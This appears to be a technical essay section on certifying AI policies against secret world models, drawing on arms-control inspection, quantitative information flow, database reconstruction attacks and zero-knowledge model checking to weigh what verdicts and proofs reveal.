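### Why inspection can make an agreement fail

Arms control offers the closest parallel to this argument, because a state must also prove something to a rival without exposing too much else. Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states could save enormous sums by agreeing not to arm. States could prevent cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that they often refuse because inspectors who can detect cheating can also find weaknesses.

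Their model has a state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let $\tau$ be the probability that monitoring detects an attempt to arm. It has to be at least some minimum, $\underline{\tau}$, or the first state will be tempted to cheat. But more openness may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, $W(\tau)$, and the agreement is safe only while

$$1 + \delta W(\tau) - k + \delta\left[\lambda N + (1-\lambda)V\right] \le \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

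The right-hand side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and later, where $\delta$ is below 1 because the states value the future less than the present. The 1 on the left is the value of the present period, which the states have already divided. The monitoring state could attack and receive $W(\tau)$ in the next period. The other state could shut out the inspectors and pay $k$ to arm, which succeeds with probability $\lambda$. It gets $N$ if it succeeds and $V$, its value without an agreement, if it fails. If the left side is larger than the right, no division gives both states as much as they could get by breaking the agreement, so one of them will break it.

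Only $W(\tau)$ changes with openness, so there is a highest safe level, $\overline{\tau}$. When the monitoring state can't learn enough from outside, an agreement is possible only if $\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}$. If detecting cheating requires $\tau = 0.7$ but anything above 0.5 would tempt the monitoring state to attack, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one they could trust.

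Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. If an owner refused to open its world model only because it wanted to protect its armed forces, a rival might similarly suspect it of hiding something about its AI policy.

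In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal stocks of war material so low that they were tolerable only while other countries didn't know about them. Ministers feared that France, which Britain had promised to help against a German attack, would stop believing the promise. Disclosure can therefore harm a secret's owner through what its friends learn, even though the owner is focused on its rival.

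The theory doesn't imply that every such agreement must fail. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Better design let the owner reveal less while providing the same assurance, and the remedies for certification would have to do the same.

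Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. This does not mean fear of exposure caused all of that arming, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The comparison with certification is also imperfect. An auditor of a world model may see a description of much of the country, whereas an inspector at a missile factory sees one site. But a computer can check a file without showing it to anyone, which is harder to arrange for a physical site such as a palace.

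Daley applies the theory to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. The chips in one data centre may serve business, intelligence and the armed forces, so monitoring the runs could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power. Fearing this, each side restricts access. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access.

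How much access is enough is partly a political decision. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The same would apply to premise 3, because a government could insist on seeing the whole model even after its own experts had accepted a proof about a hidden model.

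The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "superintelligence". The American side expects it to cover methods of testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the US Treasury Secretary as saying they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That commitment does not by itself give either side access to the other's models.

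## What pass-or-fail answers give away

An owner might keep its world model and proofs secret and tell the rival only which policies pass or fail. But every verdict depends on the model, so a rival that knows the specification can work backwards from verdicts to facts.

In the power-grid example, a policy that adds $x$ MW passes only if $L + x \le 30$, where $L$ is the secret site's draw. If the rival learns that $x = 4$ passes, $L$ is at most 26, which leaves 27 of the 31 possible values. If it also learns that $x = 10$ fails, $L$ must be above 20, and only the six values from 21 to 26 remain.

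A rival that can choose the policies learns faster. It can use binary search, in which each question splits the remaining values as evenly as possible. With $L = 25$, the search might run like this:

| Added load | Verdict | Values of $L$ still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 15 MW | fail | 16 to 30 |
| 7 MW | fail | 24 to 30 |
| 3 MW | pass | 24 to 27 |
| 5 MW | pass | 24 or 25 |
| 6 MW | fail | 25 |

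Five questions chosen in this way always find $L$, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^5 = 32$ cases and there are only 31.

The rival can learn $L$ without intending to spy. An engineer who only wanted to know how much load the grid could take would ask similar questions, and learning that the answer is 5 MW gives away $L$. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the pass-or-fail answers themselves leak the information. A certificate that anyone can read leaks at least as much, since it includes a pass-or-fail answer.

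### Measuring leakage in bits

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer science that measures, usually in bits, how much a program's output reveals about a secret input. An answer that halves the number of equally likely possibilities reveals one bit. The pass at 4 MW reveals $\log_2(31/27)$, or about 0.2 bits. On its own, the failure at 10 MW would reveal $\log_2(31/10)$, or about 1.6 bits.

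Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), bases the measure on an attacker who gets one guess. Let $V(X)$ be the probability that the best guess at the secret $X$ is right, and $V(X|Y)$ the average probability once the attacker has seen the output $Y$. The leakage is

$$\log_2 \frac{V(X|Y)}{V(X)}, \qquad \text{where} \quad V(X|Y) = \sum_{y} \max_{x} P(y|x)\,P(x).$$

No term in the sum can be larger than $V(X)$, so a program with $k$ possible outputs can multiply the probability of a correct guess by at most $k$. A series of $n$ pass-or-fail answers has at most $2^n$ possible outcomes, so it leaks at most $n$ bits, no matter how the rival chooses its questions.

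The secrecy cost of pass-or-fail answers depends on how much harm each revealed fact would do, which the number of bits does not measure. Each verdict reveals at most one bit, so if a model contains a million numbers of 16 bits each, a thousand verdicts reveal at most 1,000 of its 16 million bits, or less than 0.01 per cent. But the rival can choose which bits to go after. Locating a hidden site among 1,000 map squares takes about ten bits, so the same thousand verdicts might locate a hundred sites. A single verdict could reveal whether a power grid would survive the loss of a particular line.

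An average can also hide a rare but complete leak. Smith describes a program that prints its secret number if the number is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. For a 16-bit secret, the program leaks only about 2.2 bits by an older measure based on Shannon entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty, but the attacker learns the whole secret one time in eight. Certification leaks unevenly in the same way. In the grid example, a policy that adds 1 MW fails only if $L$ is 30, so a failure reveals $L$ exactly, while a pass only rules out 30.

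An owner deciding whether to answer another question therefore needs to know how much its actual answers have revealed so far. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, show that subtracting the attacker's new uncertainty from the old can give absurd results. To adapt their example, suppose the rival is seven-eighths sure that there is no secret site, and divides the remaining eighth equally between a small site and a large one. A failed policy then proves that there is a site. The rival's Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit because it no longer has a favourite guess, so the subtraction gives a negative leakage even though the rival has learned that a site exists. Soares and colleagues instead judge both the old and new guesses by the best information now available. The old guess is then certainly wrong and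 the new one has an even chance of being right, so the leakage is positive.

The leakage from a single question also doesn't show how quickly leakage grows over a series of questions. Smith compares binary search with guessing a password. One question of either kind leaks one bit by Smith's measure, but $k$ password guesses can distinguish only $k + 1$ cases, while $k$ steps of binary search can distinguish $2^k$. Much of a world model consists of limits, such as the capacity of a power line or the minimum size of a fuel reserve. The rival can use pass-or-fail answers to find these limits by binary search, so it usually has the faster method.

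### Rebuilding a whole database

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that too many accurate answers can expose nearly everything in a database, even if no question is about a single entry. Their database has $n$ entries, each 0 or 1, which could record whether each of $n$ sites is military. An attacker may name any group of sites and ask how many are military, and the owner replies with a number that is wrong by at most $E$.

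If every reply is within $E$ of the true count, an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most $4E$ of the entries by finding a candidate database that agrees with every reply to within $E$. The sites that the candidate wrongly lists as military form one of these groups. The true count for that group is zero, so the owner's reply was at most $E$ and the candidate's count is at most $2E$. By the same reasoning, the candidate misses at most $2E$ real military sites. With 1,000 sites and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

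Asking about every possible group drawn from 1,000 sites is impossible, because it would take $2^{1000}$ questions. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that if the errors are small compared with $\sqrt{n}$, an attacker can recover almost all the entries with ordinary computing power and roughly $n(\log n)^2$ questions about random groups. *Make Up Your Mind* (Bun, Steinke and Ullman, 2016) later reported that a fixed set of questions, whose size grows only in proportion to $n$, is enough to rule out differential privacy (a formal limit on what the answers reveal about any one entry) at that level of accuracy. An owner who wants to answer many questions must therefore make the answers considerably less accurate.

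The theorem is about counts, so applying it to certification means first working out counts from pass-or-fail verdicts. If a policy's verdict depends on how many sites in a chosen group are military, a rival can use binary search to find a count between 0 and 1,000 in ten verdicts. It could then combine the counts from many groups. Real policies would rarely let a rival choose groups so freely, so it would probably need many more verdicts than the theorem suggests.

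The US Census Bureau tried reconstruction on its own data. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks, which can have as few as one resident. It kept individual records confidential but assumed that tables compiled from them were safe to publish. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct records of each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from published data alone that every reconstructed record was right, with ages grouped into 38 bands. Within those blocks, an attacker could also infer, with 95 per cent accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people outside their block's most common group.

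Critics had already attacked the Bureau's earlier claim that reconstruction could be used to identify 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fitted the tables, each matching different names to the records. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) reports an experiment by Ruggles and Van Riper, who assigned ages and sexes at random from national figures and assumed that 78 per cent of people belonged to their block's majority race and ethnicity. Their method matched 41 per cent of records, compared with 45 per cent for the Bureau's attack.

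*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) replied that the comparison with random guessing was flawed, and that Muralidhar's analysis gave results similar to the Bureau's once the mathematics was corrected. The critics maintained their position in *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), which argues that for over 90 per cent of people, reconstruction is little more than looking up the published tables.

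The critics' points should give little reassurance to a state with secrets to protect. The objection about many possible reconstructions is weaker against the later results, which count blocks where the published data confirm the answer. Random guessing works well on average because most people resemble their neighbours, but it fails for the 3.4 million who don't, and a secret military site also differs from its surroundings. If an attacker can look up most of the records, the tables never protected them much. The difference in scale is a better reason to be cautious about the comparison, since the Bureau published nearly 500 figures for every resident and a certification scheme might issue only a few verdicts for each facility in its model.

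### Limiting the questions

The simplest defence is to cap the number of verdicts. After two questions in the grid example, even the best search leaves the rival with seven or eight possible values. But developers usually need many attempts to get a policy right, and a cap would make them stop early. The cap also has to last as long as the secret, because if the site's draw never changes, a rival asking one question a year can work it out in five years. Rivals could evade separate caps by pooling their answers, so the owner would need one cap shared by everyone who might cooperate.

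Limiting the number of questions does little to prevent leakage if each answer is detailed. In *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni describe an attacker who has a table of ten anonymous hospital patients and wants to find one man's record. The attacker may ask only two questions, but learning facts such as the man's age or postcode raises the chance of picking the right record from 10 to 60 per cent. A verifier that reported a policy's probability of safety to six decimal places would have about a million possible answers, so a single answer could leak nearly 20 bits. An owner worried about leakage should have the verifier report only pass or fail.

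The parties could also agree that only the owner may propose policies, so that the rival can't steer a binary search. But one purpose of a shared model is to let states check each other's AI systems. Before the rival's system can operate equipment on the owner's grid, someone must test the rival's policy against facts the owner wants to hide. The rival could write a policy that adds exactly 15 MW beside a suspected military site and does nothing else. A joint panel might reject such an obvious probe, but it would have trouble recognising one inside a policy that also did useful work. The panel's reviews would also slow down honest developers.

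Batching makes the rival submit all its policies before it gets any answers, so it can't use one answer to choose the next policy. In the grid example, a batch of five policies can divide the 31 values into at most six groups, which leaks at most 2.6 bits. Five policies submitted one at a time leak almost 5 bits. However, batching prevents developers from correcting a policy and trying again within the same batch.

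Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate the difference with numbered envelopes. One envelope contains a secret, and every other envelope contains a note identifying it. Someone who can read each note before choosing the next envelope needs to open at most two, while someone who must choose them all in advance may have to open nearly all of them. But Boreale and Pampaloni also prove that batches can eventually extract as much information as questions asked one by one. A single batch of 30 policies, adding from 1 to 30 MW, would reveal $L$ exactly. So would two batches of five, because the first leaves at most six values and the second can separate them. Batching therefore protects the owner only if the size and number of batches are also limited.

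### Why a refusal is an answer

An owner might publish passes and withhold failures. This can work for the owner's own policies, because the rival doesn't know which ones the owner has tried. In the grid example, the rival would learn only that a policy adding 5 MW had passed, which leaves 26 possible values of $L$. But if the rival assumes that the owner always certifies the largest safe load, it can infer from this one pass that $L$ is 25. The owner could certify only multiples of 5 MW, so that the same pass would fit any value from 21 to 25, but this would waste up to 4 MW of safe capacity.

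Staying silent about failures doesn't hide them from the rival when the rival submitted the policies. If certificates normally follow within a month and none arrives, the rival knows that its policy failed. The owner could withhold some certificates at random to create doubt, but it would then lose the use of some safe policies.

Refusing to answer only when the truth would expose a secret can reveal as much as answering. Suppose the rival knows that three bases draw 15 MW in total, and asks how much the largest draws. The true answer is 5 MW, which would show that each base draws 5 MW, so the owner refuses. The owner could have given any higher figure, because it would have left some doubt about which base draws what. The rival can therefore infer from the refusal that the answer is 5 MW.

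The remedy is for the owner not to use the secret when deciding whether to answer. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, calls this simulatable auditing. The rival could work out for itself whether the owner would refuse, so it learns nothing new from a refusal.

*What's the Over/Under?* (Sweet, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2018) applies such a rule to a scenario similar to that of rival states. Ships from several nations must evacuate people from islands after a disaster, but each nation wants to hide its ships' positions and exact capacities. A coordinator finds suitable ships by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ship is within a certain distance of an island. Before a nation answers, software calculates how likely the coordinator would be to guess the secret after each possible reply. If either reply would raise that chance above a fixed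 limit, the nation refuses the question, whatever the true answer is. Sweet and colleagues prove that their method never underestimates the leakage, and it is much faster than earlier methods of similar precision.

Suppose the power grid's owner applies the rule to keep the rival's chance of guessing $L$ at one in ten or less. It must refuse to test a policy that adds 5 MW, because a failure would leave only five possible values of $L$. Apart from policies whose verdicts are obvious in advance, it can test only those that add between 10 and 21 MW. All of these fail, so the owner keeps its secret but can't certify any useful load.

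With a limit of one in four, the owner could test the 5 MW policy and certify it. It would then have to refuse to test 6 MW, because a failure would reveal $L$ exactly. But this calculation assumes that the rival initially considered all 31 values possible. If satellite images had already shown that $L$ was at least 23, the pass at 5 MW would leave only three values, and the rival's chance of guessing correctly would be one in three, above the limit.

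## Proving that a policy passes a hidden model

The rival can't take the owner's word that a policy passes, because the owner could call any policy safe. But a certificate that the rival can read would also reveal the secret site's draw.

Cryptographers have two tools for this situation. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, so nobody can change it later. A zero-knowledge proof can then convince a checker that a statement about that value is true, while revealing nothing else. If both tools work for a whole world model, the third premise of the secrecy argument is false, because the rival can trust a certificate without seeing the model.

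### Sealing the secret number

A commitment scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 suits the grid example. The parties agree on a group of prime order $p$, which is a set of $p$ elements with a rule for multiplying them, and on two of its elements, $g$ and $h$. In a suitable group, anyone can compute $g^k$ from $k$, but no ordinary computer can practically recover $k$ from $g^k$, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. The scheme requires that nobody know which power of $g$ equals $h$.

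To seal $L$, the owner picks a random number $r$ and publishes

$$c = g^{L} h^{r}.$$

For every other value of $L$, exactly one $r$ would have produced the same $c$. The commitment fits all 31 values equally well, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell from it that $L$ is 25. Cryptographers call such a scheme perfectly hiding.

The scheme also binds the owner. To claim later that it had sealed 10, the owner would need a number $r'$ with $g^{10}h^{r'} = g^{25}h^{r}$. But then $h = g^{15/(r'-r)}$, so the owner would have solved the discrete logarithm problem.

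Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them, so the rival can do arithmetic on a number it can't see. It knows that the grid copes if $30 - x - L$ is not negative, and it computes

$$d = g^{30-x} / c = g^{30-x-L}\, h^{-r},$$

which is a commitment to exactly that number. The owner now has to prove that the number in $d$ is not negative. Exponents wrap round at $p$, so $-1$ is the same as $p-1$, and the owner instead proves that the number lies between 0 and 31. It commits separately to five binary digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and chooses the random parts so that

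$$c_0 \cdot c_1^{2} \cdot c_2^{4} \cdot c_3^{8} \cdot c_4^{16} = d,$$

which the rival can check. For $x = 5$ the number is 0, and so are all five digits. For $x = 6$ it is $-1$, or $p-1$, which is far too large for five binary digits, so the owner has no proof to give.

### Proving something about a sealed digit

Suppose first that the owner wants to prove that a commitment $c_i$ contains 0. It must then know a number $s$ with $c_i = h^s$, and it can prove this without revealing $s$:

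1. The owner picks a random $k$ and sends $t = h^k$.
2. The rival replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. The owner sends $z = k + es$.
4. The rival checks that $h^z = t \cdot c_i^{\,e}$.

A proof of this kind needs three properties. The first, completeness, means that an honest owner always passes, which holds because $h^{k+es} = h^k (h^s)^e$. The second, soundness, means that an owner making a false claim almost always fails. An owner who could answer two different challenges $e$ and $e'$ after sending the same $t$ could compute $s = (z - z')/(e - e')$ from the answers $z$ and $z'$. An owner who doesn't know $s$ can therefore prepare for only one of the $p$ possible challenges.

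Zero knowledge means that the rival learns only that the claim is true. Anyone could write a convincing record of such a conversation by choosing $e$ and $z$ first and then computing $t = h^z c_i^{-e}$, so the real record contains nothing that the rival couldn't have written alone. The conversation convinces the rival only because the owner had to send $t$ before seeing $e$.

The owner must also hide whether the digit is 0 or 1, so it runs two of these proofs side by side, one for $c_i$ and one for $c_i/g$, which contains 0 when the digit is 1. The rival sends a single challenge $e$, which the owner may split into any two parts that add up to $e$. The owner can fake one proof by choosing that proof's part in advance, but it has to answer the other part honestly. The rival can't tell which proof is fake.

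The owner can skip the conversation if it computes the challenge from its own earlier messages using a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably. It can then publish one proof that any number of states can check.

With such a proof for $x = 5$, the rival knows that the policy passes for the sealed value of $L$, but that value could still be any of 26. Algebra on $c$ cannot show whether the owner sealed the site's true draw.

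### Putting formal verification into zero knowledge

A verifier for a whole grid or economy has to check far more than one sum. Verification software often turns a safety question into a logical formula that only an unsafe run could satisfy. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no unsafe run exists. The proof that it is unsatisfiable is a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction. Each step combines two earlier statements. For example, "$A$ or $B$" and "not $A$, or $C$" together imply "$B$ or $C$".

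Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, found an efficient way to prove that such a chain of deductions exists without showing it. They write each statement as a polynomial whose roots stand for its terms, so a deduction can be checked by testing whether two polynomials are equal. The checker compares them at a random point, where two different polynomials almost never have the same value. The checker learns only the number of steps in the chain and the number of terms in its longest statement. Their software confirmed the safety of four Linux and Windows device drivers in under five minutes each, but only for a limited number of passes through each loop. Harder programs took up to three hours, and the software ran out of memory on a proof with 600,000 steps.

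Much verification also needs arithmetic, which is awkward to express in pure logic. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extended the method to formulas with whole numbers and functions. A general-purpose system had needed almost two hours for a proof with six steps, while the new system handled 200,000 steps in about three hours. It is faster partly because it reveals how often each rule of deduction occurs. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built a similar system for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. Their system could prove in zero knowledge 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 per cent of those in its large mathematics library, taking at most four and a half minutes per theorem.

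These systems mainly hide the argument for a public statement, but in certification the statement itself contains the secrets. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, point out that only hiding the formula would let a dishonest prover substitute another one. The grid's owner could prove a valid theorem about a site that draws no power. They prevent this by dividing the formula into a secret design and a public requirement, and checking that the two fit together. They applied the method to computer chips, so that before a buyer sees a circuit, the vendor can prove that it meets a public specification.

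For software, someone must also prove that the formula describes the program, a step that Luo and colleagues left out. *ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds it. The first phase proves that a computer correctly translated the program into a formula and commits to that formula, and the second proves the result about it. On ten test cases, checking the second phase was on average about 11 times as fast as with the 2022 method.

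### Zero-Knowledge Model Checking

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026), which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded, is the closest work to certification against a world model. It concerns systems that move from state to state indefinitely. The secret parts are the states in which the system may start, $S_0$, and the steps it may take, $T$. The public parts are the list of all conceivable states, the specification, a commitment to the system and a certificate.

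One of their examples is a protocol for opening a connection between two computers. The first computer sends a request and waits a random time for an answer. If none comes, it tries again, up to three attempts. The specification requires that the computer not wait forever. A small public automaton follows the system and marks certain steps, here those spent waiting. The system violates the specification only if some run contains infinitely many marked steps.

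The certificate is a ranking function $V$, which gives each combination of a system state $s$ and an automaton state $q$ a whole number or infinity. It has to be finite at the start. For every step the system can take to a new combination $(s', q')$, it must satisfy

$$V(s,q) \ge V(s',q'),$$

and on marked steps the inequality must be strict. Since a whole number can't fall below zero, a run can contain only finitely many marked steps. While the computer in the example waits, $V = 2^9 + 1 - 2^8 \cdot \text{done} + \text{delay}$, where "done" counts earlier attempts and "delay" is the waiting time left. Each tick of the clock lowers the delay by 1. A new attempt subtracts 256 and adds a new delay of at most 255, so $V$ falls then too.

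Proving that a system avoids something, such as overloading the grid, requires only an invariant, as *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* explains. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that no step can destroy. A ranking function $V$ can express this by being 0 in a set of safe states and infinite elsewhere. The system starts in that set and never leaves it, because $V$ can't rise.

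#### Listing every forbidden step

Berrang and colleagues offer two schemes. The explicit-state scheme lists every conceivable step that would break the certificate, and the owner proves that none of them is in the secret system.

In the grid example, the state is the total load, a whole number from 0 to 130 MW, and $V$ is 0 for loads up to 100 MW and infinite above that. A forbidden step goes from one of the 101 safe loads to one of the 30 unsafe ones, so there are $101 \times 30 = 3{,}030$ forbidden steps. The owner's secret system contains a step from 95 to 100 MW, which is not on the list of forbidden steps.

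The owner encodes its steps in a polynomial that equals 1 at points representing real steps and 0 at all other points, and commits to that polynomial. The owner must prove that the polynomial is 0 at every forbidden point $e_1, \dots, e_n$. This holds exactly when $(X - e_1)\cdots(X - e_n)$ divides the polynomial, which the owner can prove with two group elements, however long the list is. A second polynomial does the same for the starting states.

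The commitment scheme's setup uses a secret number, and anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Berrang and colleagues assume an honest setup, such as a ceremony to which many parties contribute. A rival that takes part and destroys its own contribution doesn't have to trust the others.

The explicit scheme works for systems with any structure, but the number of possible steps grows with the square of the number of states. A system with 4,096 ($2^{12}$) states has almost 17 million possible steps.

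#### Farkas' lemma and the symbolic scheme

The symbolic scheme avoids listing states. It describes the system by linear inequalities with secret coefficients, and turns the certificate's conditions into claims that certain sets of inequalities have no common solution. Each set has the form

$$A_s y \le b_s \ \text{(secret)}, \qquad G_p y \le h_p \ \text{(public)},$$

where the public part describes a violation. Farkas' lemma makes such a claim easy to prove. If linear inequalities have no common solution, it is always possible to multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to a plain contradiction. The owner therefore needs only to prove that it knows multipliers $\lambda, \mu \ge 0$ with

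$$A_s^{T}\lambda + G_p^{T}\mu = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad b_s^{T}\lambda + h_p^{T}\mu < 0.$$

In the grid example, let $y$ be the load after the policy acts. The secret inequality is $y \le 70 + L + x$, which for $x = 5$ means $y \le 100$. A violation is $y \ge 101$, or $-y \le -101$. Adding the two inequalities, each with multiplier 1, gives $0 \le -1$, a contradiction. In general, the owner must show that $(70 + L + x) - 101$ is at most $-1$, or equivalently that $30 - x - L$ is not negative. The hand-made proof with five binary digits was the simplest case of this scheme.

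The multipliers stay secret too. In the prototype they must be whole numbers below a fixed limit, so the scheme may fail to certify some safe systems, but it won't certify an unsafe one.

A real system produces thousands of these claims. To save work, the owner combines them into one weighted sum, using powers of a random number as the weights. The owner learns that number only after committing to everything, so a false claim would almost certainly make the total wrong. Multiplying two such sums produces cross terms that mix different claims, and a cheating owner could use a cross term to cancel an error that has the same power of the random number. Berrang and colleagues therefore choose exponents such as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9, none of which lies halfway between two others.

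#### What the prototype can handle

The tests of both schemes used a machine with 32 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. The times below are for making and checking the proof. DHCP is the protocol that assigns a computer its network address, and the schedulers share a processor among programs.

| System | States | Explicit scheme | Symbolic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small connection protocol | about 390 | 2 s, 0.2 s | 1 min, 10 s |
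| DHCP, short waits | about 3,600 | 1 min, 38 s | 25 min, 3 min |
| DHCP, long waits | about 2 million | not run | 25 min, 3 min |
| Scheduler, 4 programs | about 300 | 0.7 s, 0.3 s | 68 min, 8 min |
| Scheduler, 5 programs | about 1,200 | 12 s, 3 s | out of memory |

The explicit scheme's times don't include listing the forbidden steps, which took 31 minutes for the smaller DHCP system and exceeded the two-hour limit for somewhat larger ones. This listing limits the explicit scheme to about $2^{12}$ states, while the symbolic scheme reached about $2^{21}$.

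The amount of computation the symbolic scheme needs depends on the number of rules, not the number of states. Longer waits add states to the DHCP system but no rules, so the proof takes no longer. The schedulers have few states but many rules, and the one with five programs produced 38,427 claims, too many for the machine to handle.

### A policy inside a world model

Berrang and colleagues treat the secret system as a whole with a single owner. Applying their method to certification means dividing the system into a policy and a world model, an extension they did not build. In each state, the policy selects an action and the world model determines which states can follow, so together they define the system's possible steps.

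#### Secret model, known policy

Both sides may know the policy, for example because the rival wants to certify its own AI system for use on the owner's grid. The owner makes the proof, since only the owner knows the model. The owner should use the same commitment for every policy, because otherwise it could seal $L = 25$ for one proof and $L = 5$ for the next.

The explicit scheme could be adapted fairly simply. The owner would commit once to a polynomial over every combination of state, action and next state. For each policy, the two sides would then list the forbidden combinations that use the policy's actions, and the owner would prove that none of them occurs. A new policy would change only the public list. This would require a larger polynomial, and the rival would have to give its policy to the owner.

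#### Secret policy, known model

In this case the rival can see the world model, and the secret is the AI system. This is useful to a state or company that wants to protect its technology, but it does not hide military or economic secrets in the model. The owner would have to remove those before sharing the model.

#### Both secret

If one state owns both, it can commit to $x$ as well as $L$. The rival multiplies the two commitments to get a commitment to $x + L$, then checks a proof that the sum is at most 30. It learns much less about $L$ than if it knew $x$, because $x$ might be 0 and a pass is therefore consistent with every value of $L$ from 0 to 30. This advantage lasts only until the rival can observe how much load the new equipment adds. In larger models, checking a policy may require multiplying its numbers by the model's numbers. The symbolic scheme already includes proofs about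 products of secret numbers, though it uses them for a different purpose.

The hardest case is when the rival's policy and the owner's model are both secret, because neither side then knows enough to make the proof. The two sides would need secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs to each other. Researchers have built small model checkers of this type. Luo and colleagues describe a tool that takes a secret formula from each of two parties and is good at finding an assignment that satisfies both. But a safety proof requires showing that no such assignment exists, and for that the tool would have to try every possible assignment.

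### What the proofs do not yet cover

The world models in Dalrymple's proposal return sets of probability distributions. Zero-Knowledge Model Checking covers only part of this, because it lets a state have several possible successors but assigns them no probabilities. So it could handle a site whose power draw might be anything from 0 to 30 MW, but it couldn't use the known failure rate of a transformer.

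Outside zero knowledge, certificates for probabilities exist. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, use a function that falls on average as the system runs. If it is at most $\alpha$ at the start and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

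With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$, this is 0.999999. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) discusses simplified models that are closer to sets of distributions because they give a range for each probability, but finds them hard to build for large systems.

For a model with finitely many states, the average is a sum of public values, each multiplied by a secret probability. Commitments like Pedersen's handle such sums well, so the extension looks feasible. Continuous quantities such as voltage would need new cryptographic routines, which Berrang and colleagues leave to future work.

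The policy will probably be a neural network, which adds a further difficulty. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can prove properties of secret networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, about 10,000 times the size that earlier methods could handle. A proof takes five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. But the two properties are fairness and local robustness (small changes to an input don't change the output), and neither requires a model of how the output affects the world. Neustroev and colleagues do certify neural networks that control a physical system, but only for textbook problems such as balancing a pendulum.

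Even without neural networks, the gap in scale is large. Two million states correspond to 21 yes-or-no facts, while a grid with 1,000 lines, each working or broken, has $2^{1000}$ states. The symbolic scheme does not depend on the number of states, but most of its claims come from a term $n m^2 |\delta|$, where $n$ is the number of rules in the system, $m$ the number of cases in the ranking function and $|\delta|$ the number of steps in the automaton. A model with 10,000 rules, 10 cases and 3 automaton steps would give 3 million claims, about 78 times the number that exhausted the prototype's memory. Dividing them into batches would save memory, but the owner would still have to prove them all. Someone must also find an ordinary certificate for the model before anyone can turn that certificate into a zero-knowledge proof.

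Finally, the proof covers only the policy that the owner committed to, and the owner might run a different one. The owner could address this by proving, for each action, that the committed policy chose it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes zkCNN, a protocol of this type for image-recognition networks. A dishonest prover can't get the checker to accept an output that differs from the committed network's. zkCNN also offers proofs of a network's overall accuracy, but its designers never defined security for these proofs, so it is unclear what they guarantee.

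Proofs for each action may also come too late. A controller that acts every second can't wait minutes for a proof, although a rival could check its actions afterwards. And no proof about one AI system can rule out that the owner is also running a second, uncertified one.

### Secrets in the public certificate

Berrang and colleagues warn that their cryptography protects only the secret parts. In the extreme case, the public specification or certificate determines the whole system, so anyone who can check the proof can reconstruct the system. They leave users responsible for choosing specifications and certificates that are safe to publish, and call a systematic method for choosing them an open problem.

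Their own example shows how this happens. The ranking function for the connection protocol is infinite when the computer is waiting and "done" equals 3. Since the system never reaches a state with an infinite value, a reader can infer that the computer stops trying to connect after three attempts.

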